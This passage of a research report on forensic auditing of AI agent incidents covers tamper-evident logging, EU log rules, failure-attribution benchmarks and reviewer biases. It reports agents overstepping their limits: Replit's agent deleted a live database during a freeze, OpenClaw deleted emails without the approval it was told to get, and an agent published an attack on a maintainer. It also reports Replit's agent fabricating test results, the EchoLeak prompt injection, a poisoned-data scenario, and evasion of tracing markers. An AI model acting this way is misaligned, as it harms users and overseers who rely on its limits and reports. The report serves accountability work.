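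*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agents under suspicion produce the record. Its design puts recorders, called witnesses, at five points that an agent has to pass to act: calling a model, calling a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. The witnesses are ordinary software without a language model, so the text they record can't redirect them. Each witness numbers the events on its channel in sequence, adds them to a hash chain and regularly publishes a summary hash to a log that nobody can rewrite.

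The sequence numbers for recorded tool calls have to come from a separate system that the agent can't control. If that system numbers five calls and someone later removes the third, the auditor sees 1, 2, 4, 5 and knows that a call is missing. If the agent's own software did the numbering, it could skip the third call and number the others 1 to 4, leaving no gap.

A dishonest operator might also control the witness. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can guard against this within one organisation, so they rely on comparing records across several. If the insurer's log shows four calls to the model and the model company's log shows five, someone has to explain the difference. A witness also can't record anything that bypasses it, so the deployer must list every unwatched channel before anyone can call the record complete. *HANSARD* is only a proposed design, and it is unclear whether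 companies could afford all this recording at full scale.

Before the system starts work, the deployer publishes a sealed statement of which channels it will record and how long it will keep the records. This part of the design would be easy to adopt, and it lets an auditor later distinguish evidence that nobody promised to keep from evidence that has gone missing. The statement also limits what the auditor may conclude. Without sealed records, an auditor may offer only hypotheses. A sealed and complete trace supports a description of what happened, but a claim about cause also requires replays.

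### When the model changes

Many deployers don't have a copy of the model they use. If the insurer's agent sends its requests to a model on another company's servers, the insurer can log the version name it receives, but it can't hash the weights. The model company may update or withdraw the model without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators therefore need "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between an observed output and the exact model version, configuration, document store and serving conditions that produced it. Without this link, an auditor has to assume that the model under examination is the one that made the decision.

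Two incidents that Ezell and colleagues recount show why the link has to cover so much. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the company was unsure afterwards which of several training changes was responsible. An auditor who used the updated model to examine a conversation from the previous week would have been testing a noticeably different system. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok made it raise a claim about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A hash of the weights wouldn't have revealed that change, because the system prompt isn't part of the weights.

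Once the old version of the model is gone, an auditor can still read the text the insurer logged, but re-running the claim tests only the newer model. Sardianos and colleagues would then withhold any finding about cause, which seems too strict for the refused claim. If the draft refusal quotes a clause that exists only in the outdated policy, the auditor can trace the clause to that policy without re-running anything. The old version matters more for finding out why the model didn't check the date, or how often it makes that mistake.

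### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs, all limited to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd: the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems it doesn't mention the context window, the model version or the retrieved documents, so a log could arguably comply and still lack information an auditor needs.

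Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers have a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* text. Financial institutions, which probably include the insurer, must keep their logs with the other documents that financial services law requires.

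None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the high-risk rules, including the three articles, until December 2027 at the earliest, but did not change the articles' wording. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies also lack detailed guidance. One technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published, and the rest are still in development, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

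Six months is a short time to keep records that an audit may need. A claimant may need that long to exhaust the insurer's complaints procedure, and a lawsuit can begin years later. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping hashes, which take up little storage, for years, even if companies delete the contents sooner. An old copy of a document that turns up in court could then still be authenticated against its hash.

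### Privacy and zero retention

Data protection law can override even the six-month minimum. A full record of the refused claim contains the claimant's health information, and under EU law a company should generally delete personal data it no longer needs. *aiAuthZ* offers a partial solution. The system encrypts the contents of each entry and later makes them unrecoverable, while keeping the entry's hash, number and outcome. The chain still verifies and includes an entry for the deletion. This preserves proof that the agent refused the claim but loses the text that would explain why. A claimant who kept a copy of the form might still be able to show that it matches the stored hash.

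Evidence can disappear much earlier under commercial contracts. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention" agreements, under which they normally stored nothing. A hospital or insurer has good reason to want such an agreement, because the provider can't leak data it hasn't stored.

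The zero-retention agreement removes the model company's copy, which could have exposed a gap in the insurer's log. The insurer can still keep its own log, but an auditor then has only that record, held by a party with an interest in the result. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend when an investigation looks likely, with longer periods for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Companies could also limit who qualifies for zero retention.

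### Two deletions with poor records

Much of the public account of the Replit deletion of July 2025 comes from the AI agent that carried it out. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when database queries came back empty. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, but there is no such confirmation of the reason. The agent also reportedly fabricated records, including test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, so its other statements deserve little trust.

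Even the extent of the damage is uncertain. The agent had ruled out a rollback to an earlier state of the project. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but his own post, which LatestLY reproduced, says the rollback worked. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent was wrong when it said it had deleted the database, and that he should have challenged that statement.

The rollback he used to recover the data may have altered the record of how the damage happened, because Replit's rollbacks also cover "any database changes and AI conversation context", according to company documentation quoted by The Stack. A copy of the database's command log, made before the recovery and stored where the agent couldn't write to it, would have shown which commands ran, when, and under whose account. A record of permissions would have shown whether the freeze on changes was a technical block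 or only an instruction. Masad's announcement that Replit would separate test databases from live ones suggests it was only an instruction.

The main witness in the OpenClaw case of February 2026, Summer Yue, works on AI alignment at Meta and admits that she doesn't fully know what happened. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, she summed up this instruction as "Confirm before acting." Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it attempted to. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer to kill its processes, which would have erased anything held only in memory.

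Yue said the instruction was lost because her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the shortening of earlier context. She also said that she had previously deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but that she might have missed one and hadn't figured out that part. A record of the context window from just after compaction could have helped test both explanations. It would have shown whether her instruction was still there, and might have shown any leftover instruction to be proactive.

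Nobody has published that text. Yue did publish a screenshot of the agent's apology, in which the agent also said it had saved a new rule to its memory, which was to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then act. If it did, its memory had changed before anyone could have copied it as evidence.

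## Reconstructing what happened from the record

An auditor who has the insurer's records starts by putting them in order. For the refused claim, the entries come from the claims system, the agent's trace and the approval log, and each may run on its own clock. The auditor can look for an event that appears in two of them, such as the draft reaching the employee's queue, and use it to correct for the difference. With invented times, the merged timeline might look like this:

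| Time | Event | Source | What it drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Claim form arrives | Claims system | |
| 09:14:05 | Agent searches the document archive | Trace | Claim form |
| 09:14:06 | Search returns the 2021 policy | Trace | Search request |
| 09:14:09 | Agent looks up the claimant's earlier claims | Trace | Claim form |
| 09:14:20 | Agent drafts a refusal | Trace | 2021 policy, perhaps the form and the earlier claims |
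| 10:02:40 | Employee opens the draft | Approval log | Draft |
| 10:02:52 | Employee approves the refusal | Approval log | Draft, perhaps the form |

The last column takes the most work, because the order of events doesn't show which of them mattered. The agent looked up the earlier claims before it wrote the draft, but those claims may not have affected the draft. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through AI agents, distinguishes logs, which show what happened, from execution graphs, which show what depended on what. Each event in such a graph has an arrow coming from every event it depended on.

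The auditor should draw an arrow only where the record supports it. If the draft quotes a clause found only in the 2021 policy, the arrow from that policy is well supported. The earlier claims should get at most a dotted line, because their text was available to the model but nothing in the draft reflects it. Software can draw some of these arrows. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds the graph from a chronological log, but no benchmark of traces with known correct graphs exists for checking its results. An auditor should probably treat its arrows as leads to investigate.

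It would be easier to record at the time what the decision depended on. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes logging which passages entered the context window, rather than which documents the agent could have searched. Without that log, the insurer might correctly point out that the current policy was in the archive all along, but this wouldn't show that the model received it.

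### What an agent leaves on a computer

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) describe what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They installed OpenClaw, the software behind the deleted inbox, on a Linux virtual machine. They read its source code to learn where it might store data, then performed one action at a time, such as sending a message, adding a calendar event or having the agent start a helper agent. After each action, they saved an image of the disk and compared it with the previous image to see which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out the system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had put in.

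Investigators can now use the resulting catalogue on a real machine without repeating the experiment. Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five kinds:

| Kind of evidence | What it helps establish | Main files in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the model arrived at an action | Reasoning text in the session transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was set up to do, and what it could do | The settings file `openclaw.json` and its backups, and `SOUL.md`, which describes the agent's personality |
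| Knowledge and recall | What information the agent had accumulated | `MEMORY.md`, daily memory files, a profile of the user |
| Communication | Who told the agent what, and what they could see | Session transcripts, channel settings, uploaded files |
| Actions and effects | What the agent did | Tool calls and results in the transcripts, records of scheduled tasks |

The session transcripts are the richest source. Each tool call shares an identifier with its result, so an investigator can start from a deleted email, find the call that deleted it, and read back through the model's text to a user's message, a memory file or a scheduled task. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript. OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs for about a day. A tool call that appears in those logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript.

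The transcripts can also mislead. When the main agent starts a helper, the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An auditor who read only that file could wrongly conclude that a person gave them. Transcripts can also contain intermediate text that OpenClaw never displayed, so an entry doesn't prove that the user knew about it.

Gruber and Hilgert then classify each action by its origin. The user may have directly instructed it, the agent may have derived it from an ambiguous instruction, or the agent may have initiated it autonomously. If the evidence doesn't show which, they classify the action as indeterminate. In the insurance case, the insurer instructed the agent to draft a decision, but if the agent took the ambiguous answer as a reason to refuse, that step was an interpretation.

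Whether an action counts as "autonomous" or "derived" can depend on how far back the auditor looks. A task that runs at three in the morning has no user message just before it, but the user may have asked for the schedule a month earlier. The scale also has no place for actions that the user had forbidden. Summer Yue's agent deleted emails because she had asked it to sort her inbox, but she had also told it to wait for her approval. Neither label covers both facts.

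The study covers one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, and only what was on the disk. To see whether their five categories of evidence apply more widely, Gruber and Hilgert compared them with published inventories for AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents, and for ChatGPT's mobile app. Everything specific to AI in those inventories fitted the categories. But neither inventory contained much on reasoning or actions, in AutoGen's case partly because the earlier investigators hadn't looked for such records. The comparison therefore gives little support to those two categories, which matter most for agents.

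### Why the same request can leave different traces

When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, a list of things the agent checks periodically. They couldn't make the agent behave identically across runs, even when they held fixed everything they could control. They say this is because the model's output involves random choices, the software assembles a slightly different context window each time as memory and files change, and outside services return different responses at different times.

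Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layouts were the same on every run, but the model's reasoning text, its choice of tools and the notes it wrote to memory varied. An investigator who finds no scheduled task therefore can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. If repeating the request leaves a different trace, that doesn't mean the original record is wrong either.

OpenClaw also doesn't save the assembled context window, which is the evidence an auditor most needs. In the inbox case, the transcript should mark where the software compacted the earlier conversation, but it wouldn't contain the full text the model received afterwards. An investigator can partly recover old versions of memory files from the agent's reads and edits in the transcript, but changes that a person made directly to those files don't appear there.

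### Listing the competing explanations

Since the same record can fit several explanations, the auditor should write them down before favouring one. A piece of evidence separates explanations A and B only if it is more probable under one than under the other. In terms of odds,

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true).

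The 12-second approval is about equally probable whatever produced the draft, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the approval provides almost no evidence about why the agent refused. A clause found only in the 2021 policy is quite likely to appear in the draft if the agent relied on that policy and very unlikely otherwise, so finding it there greatly raises the odds that the agent relied on that policy.

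The system, contextual and cognitive causes that Ezell and colleagues distinguish help to make the list complete. They count the scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model and its tools, among the system factors, and they divide cognitive errors into failures of observing, understanding, deciding and acting. Applied to the refused claim, with the records that would test each explanation, the scheme gives:

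| Group | Possible explanation of the refusal | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: training | Training rewarded firm decisions over questions | Developer's documentation and change log |
| System: system prompt | Standing instructions tell the agent to refuse unclear claims | System prompt |
| System: scaffolding | The software removed the policy's date | Inputs and outputs of that component |
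| Contextual: information | The archive held an outdated policy, and an answer on the form was ambiguous | Retrieved document, claim form |
| Contextual: tools | The search ignores dates when ranking documents | Search results and tool documentation |
| Contextual: task | The insurer gave no rule for ambiguous answers | Instructions to the agent |
| Cognitive: observation | The agent overlooked a date that was in the context window | Context window, reasoning trace |
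| Cognitive: understanding | The agent took account of the date but treated the policy as current | Context window, reasoning trace |
| Cognitive: decision | The agent identified the ambiguity but refused without asking the claimant | Reasoning trace, draft |
| Cognitive: action | The agent settled on referring the claim to a person but called the wrong tool | Reasoning trace, tool calls |

Some of these explanations can be true together. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the harm. The outdated policy in the archive and the overlooked date could both be part of one chain. But the agent can't have overlooked a date that the software had already removed, so those two explanations can't both be true. An investigator could tell within minutes whether the software removed the date by checking the assembled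 context window. Telling an overlooked date from a misunderstood one is much harder, because it depends on how far the reasoning trace can be trusted.

In 2025 security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the software had failed to filter the email and the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the documentation of Copilot's defences. The answer affects the repair, since a model that can't recognise an attack needs different training from one that recognises it and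 obeys.

Some causes fit more than one group. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing the group that is most useful for finding a remedy. That is sensible for preventing the next incident, but an auditor who must also assign responsibility should be careful, because moving a cause from "system" to "contextual" can shift responsibility from the developer to the deployer.

### How access limits the finding

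An auditor can test an explanation only against the records they can get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented AI financial adviser, which they use to compare white-box, grey-box and black-box access. The adviser steers clients towards a fraudulent product for weeks, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. At first, five causes are plausible: poisoned fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt the model after its main training), a corrupted entry in the document store, hidden instructions in something the agent read, a model update, and a weakness in the checks on transactions.

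| Investigator | Evidence | What the investigator does | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white-box) | Weights, fine-tuning data, training configuration | Traces the behaviour back to training examples | Poisoned examples led to the steering | High |
| Advisory firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, document store, tool calls, transaction checks | Compares the records and tests the suspicious document | The document alone doesn't reproduce the steering, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
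| Regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs, transcripts, version names | Studies a surrogate, a stand-in for the real model | The harmful pattern is systematic, but its source could be the model or its inputs | Low |

The firm can largely rule out the document as a sufficient cause without seeing inside the model. It also found that the transaction checks ran as configured, but the configuration itself may have been bad, so the firm hasn't ruled out a weakness in the checks. The regulator learns that the provider has already updated the model, so it can't confirm its findings on the version that caused the harm.

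The confidence levels are part of the invented story, and "high" is probably too strong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. Only the provider can run them. In this story it reports a fault in its own training data, which makes the finding more credible. If it had said its data was sound and blamed the firm's document store, the firm would have had little way to check.

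Access in practice is also less uniform than the three levels suggest. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt. In the story, the firm handles this well in its incident report by grading each finding separately, with high confidence for the poisoned data, medium for how the deployment carried the behaviour through, and low for the behaviour observed from outside. An auditor of the refused insurance claim could do the same. The insurer's records might firmly establish which policy the agent used but not why the model didn't check the date.

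### Finding out who ran the agent

Unlike the insurer, which knows whose agent refused the claim, the target of an unknown agent on the internet may first have to find out whether there is an agent at all. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. In *12th February 2026*, Willison (2026) writes that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, a hint at OpenClaw. The account responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February and lists the deployer as unknown.

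In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes plotting the account's public activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The account had worked day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared 8 hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is strong evidence against a person typing everything by hand, since a person would have had to sleep. But an agent could also have worked through the night if its operator had ordered the attack, so the timeline does little to show whether the attack was autonomous or directed. Shambaugh also wrote that it remained unclear whether the operator had directed it.

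The operator then came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They had told the agent to schedule its own reminders and to blog often, and usually answered its messages in five to ten words. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh set out three explanations with his odds:

| Explanation | Some of the evidence for it | Odds |
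|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the post without instruction or approval | Research and long posts appeared too fast for a person to have written them; the operator's writing has a different style, down to the apostrophes | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved it | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and waited six days to come forward | 20% |
| A person wrote it while posing as an AI | No such attack had happened before, and people often pose as bots on an agents' social network | 5% |

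These judgements come from one person, the target of the attack, but he listed evidence against his preferred explanation and said what was missing. The only logs he had were of public activity on GitHub. The operator's messages from those 59 hours would be the most useful evidence for deciding between the first two explanations. On a standard installation, they would be in the session transcripts that Gruber and Hilgert catalogued.

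The transcripts could also help show who added the line "Don't stand down" to the agent's `SOUL.md` file. The operator didn't know when the line was added, and the agent was free to edit the file. Any edit the agent made with its own tools should appear in a transcript. If the transcripts were complete and contained no such edit, a person probably added the line.

However, those records are on the operator's machine, so a victim who can't find the operator can't use them. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim can see what the agent does but not which account is behind it, while the company hosting the model has logs linked to accounts but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems, while OpenAI separately noticed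 odd activity in one of its own evaluations. The two investigations had to be connected before it became clear that OpenAI's agent was the attacker.

Chocron and colleagues propose using a marker to link an agent to the account behind it. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive string where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference code in a support message. The body notes the time and asks model companies to search their logs from around that moment. The company whose logs contain the code can then identify the account. In tests where nobody tried to evade detection, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation.

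An operator who expects this can have software reword everything before it reaches the model. The proposal therefore uses combinations of traits that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood and habits of speech. With five traits planted in a conversation and a match declared on any three, the method detected 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 other conversations were active, that would mean about 150 false matches, so investigators would have a list of conversations to check rather than a single identified one. When an adversary knew the full list of possible traits and rewrote each one it found, the detection rate fell to 19.2%, though planting more traits recovers much of that loss. The method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

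The marker doesn't always have to be planted in advance. Chocron and colleagues accept as a marker any passage of the agent's input that is long and unusual enough to be unique in the period searched. Shambaugh's comment closing the proposal might have worked if the agent passed it to the model unchanged. But Rathbun's operator had switched between models from several companies, so investigators would have had to send the request to all of them before they deleted their logs. A match would have given investigators an account rather than a name, and could have led them to the model's inputs from that session, including any instruction from the operator to attack.

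## How reliably people and AI models find the error by reading a log

Once the auditor has a timeline of the refused claim, someone has to read it and identify the step, and the component or agent, that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. They measure it by agent-level accuracy, the share of failed runs in which the reader names the right agent or component, and step-level accuracy, the share in which the reader names exactly the right step. Step-level accuracy is harder to achieve because a reader can pick the right agent but the wrong action. In the refused claim, a reader who correctly blames the AI agent rather than the search tool still has to choose between the search at 09:14:05 and the draft at 09:14:20.

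### What AI models score

Most of the measurements are of AI models, because people read logs slowly. They start with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Software assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed the teams in the other 58. The logs average 8.7 steps for the first group and 51.6 for the second, according to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). Three annotators spent dozens of hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error that made the run fail. They were unsure about a sizeable minority of their labels.

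The benchmark tested three ways of having a language model read a log. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole log and names a step. In the step-by-step method, it receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it identifies as the decisive error. In binary search, it chooses which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. A log of 52 steps takes about six choices, and after one wrong choice the search can no longer find the error. If each choice had an 80% chance of being right, all six would be right only 26% of the time (0.8^6). The best method in the original tests named the right agent in about 54% of cases and the right step in about 14%.

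Scores on the same logs have risen a lot since then. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) quotes original step accuracies of 25.5% on the short logs and 8.8% on the long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on the benchmark with a plain prompt, and the best scored 52% on short logs and 39% on long ones. The long-log percentages correspond to a test set of 28, so 39% is only 11 logs, and one or two more correct answers could easily change the order of the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the best score today is probably higher.

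Some of the remaining errors occur even though the model's internal activations contain information about which step failed. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small open model, Qwen 7B. The classifier found the failing step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%.

Who&When's logs also omit what each agent was given to read, recording only what it wrote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from such a log in at least 21% of the 184 cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with inputs, outputs and system configuration. An AI agent that could search the full trace named the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and configuration, accuracy fell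 to 54% for components and 17% for steps. The agent found the right step nearly twice as often with the fuller record, which is good evidence for logging the assembled context window.

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labelling. It replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then injects an error, so where the error is is already known. This method produced 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on a test portion of these runs. The model named the right step 33% of the time when it read the log all at once and 64% when it read step by step. Random guessing scored 26%.

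*ReCast*'s own method, trained on other runs from the same benchmark, reached 91%. With different training data, it reached 33% on Who&When's long logs and between 27% and 36% on TraceElephant. Injected errors may have a recognisable style that a trained method can learn. Auditors usually look for errors that nobody planted, so the lower figures are a better guide to how the method would perform in an audit.

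| Failed runs | Step accuracy of AI models | What a rule that reads nothing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | 25.5% in 2025, 52% in 2026 | 16% (always the first step) |
| Who&When, long logs | 8.8% in 2025, 39% in 2026 | 12% (always the last step) |
| TraceElephant, full traces | 30% | 6% to 13% (a random step, in two of its three systems) |
| Who&When Pro, step by step | 64% | 26% (a random step) |

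Recent methods have cut costs more than they have improved accuracy. Luo and colleagues' method selects and condenses the parts of a log that led to the final result, then gives them to a model to read. In their four main comparisons, it beat the most accurate earlier method by two to three percentage points and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. The comparisons included LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps.

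The task stays difficult partly because the consequences of an early mistake are often easier to notice than the mistake itself, which can look harmless. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. The later steps were full of failed attempts to recover. The paper's method shifts some of the suspicion from a late step to the earlier steps it relied on. Using a fairly small model, it found the step labelled as the error in 48% of the short Who&When logs and 34% of the long ones.

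### What counts as the right step

A method can score very well without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif studied AI agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. On three sets of failed runs, always naming the last step as the error matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, better than every method they tested on those sets.

Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task. No single step ruins such a run, so the labelling convention marks the point where the agent gave up, nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif re-ran one model's failures and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596. When they scored only those 66, the correct answers were closer to the middle of the run, and rules based on position did little better than chance.

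The 67% to 96% range comes from those three sets, although *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites it as a finding about existing benchmarks in general. On Who&When, the best rule of this kind scores 12% on long logs and 16% on short ones. The newer models' scores of 39% and 52% therefore come from reading the logs, whereas the original 8.8% on long logs was worse than always naming the last step.

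A reader can also score lower by defining the decisive step differently from the labels. When Naagarajan and Streif had another AI model judge one of the airline sets, it mostly looked for the original cause and matched the label 41% of the time. It matched 85% of the time once they told it that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up.

The refused claim raises the same problem. The agent never asked the claimant what the ambiguous answer meant, and the log has no entry for that omission. The employee's approval makes the decisive step even harder to identify. Under Who&When's definition, it is probably the agent's use of the outdated policy. Under TraceElephant's rule, if a later component has the job of catching an error and misses it, the miss is the decisive step. If that rule were applied to people as well as software, the decisive step would be the 12-second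 approval, even though the facts are the same.

Many failed runs also contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one annotated error in 81% of the 143 traces in the TRAIL benchmark, with an average of four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore accepts several valid attributions for one failure, and argues that the single-answer design explains much of the models' poor performance. This approach is probably right for debugging, but an auditor who reports several errors still has to say which of them mattered to the outcome.

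Labels may also be biased towards the most visible steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used re-runs to locate the decisive step in 47 failures of agents that read and edit files. This step typically came 28% of the way through the run, often while the agent was still exploring, and only 6% of the decisive steps were edits. AI judges reading the same kind of log put 31% of their labels on edits, where the agent wrote down a wrong idea it had formed earlier.

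### What knowing the outcome does to a reviewer

Human auditors nearly always know the outcome of the decision they are reviewing. Knowing it makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was (hindsight bias), and a bad outcome makes the decision itself look worse (outcome bias).

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal in 1814 and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Participants who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Others read the same passage with an added sentence saying the British had won, and gave it 57%. When Fischhoff told participants to answer as they would have without knowing the result, most of the effect remained.

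*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students had all the information the doctor had. They rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the students who were asked said the outcome shouldn't count.

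Professionals also judge a decision more harshly when they know it was followed by a worse outcome. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) sent 21 cases of anaesthetic injury to 112 anaesthetists. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one in the case description lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. An auditor could likewise judge the employee's 12-second approval more harshly after learning that the claimant had gone without treatment and become seriously ill, even though the approval was equally hasty whatever happened afterwards.

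### How far reviewers agree

The AI benchmarks can't show how often people find the right step, because the correct answers are usually human labels. They can show how often people agree, but the percentage of agreement is a poor measure, since two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time by chance.

Suppose two reviewers each examine 100 refused claims, and each finds 80 refusals right and 20 wrong:

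| | Second reviewer: right | Second reviewer: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First reviewer: wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. If they had decided at random while keeping the same totals, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually used:

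κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than would be expected by chance. A kappa of 0.38 should worry a claimant because, in the table, the second reviewer would overturn only 10 of the 20 refusals that the first would overturn.

Chen and colleagues report first-round agreement for TraceElephant of 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, using Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also corrects for chance. Annotators then settled the uncertain cases together. Agreement can be much higher on a simpler question. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), people classified failures on a software benchmark, separating the agent's own errors from defects in the task, and reached a kappa of 0.929. The best AI system reached about 0.83 when it could run the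 code and tests.

### When the reviewer sees an AI's answer first

An insurer with thousands of logs will want an AI model to summarise them and suggest where the error is. This risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Wrong written advice had a similar effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors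 trained in using AI six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice was sound.

These experiments were in medicine, and the effects may differ in size for agent logs. But log readers are wrong much more often than the suggestions in the mammography experiment were. Suppose an AI model names the right step in 40% of cases, and a reviewer who sees its answer is right 80% of the time when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong. The reviewer then finds the error in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of cases. A reviewer who would find the error in more than 44% of cases alone does better without the suggestion.

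If a summary leaves out the search result that contained the newer policy, even a suspicious reviewer can't notice the omission without opening the full log.

### Review procedures that reduce error

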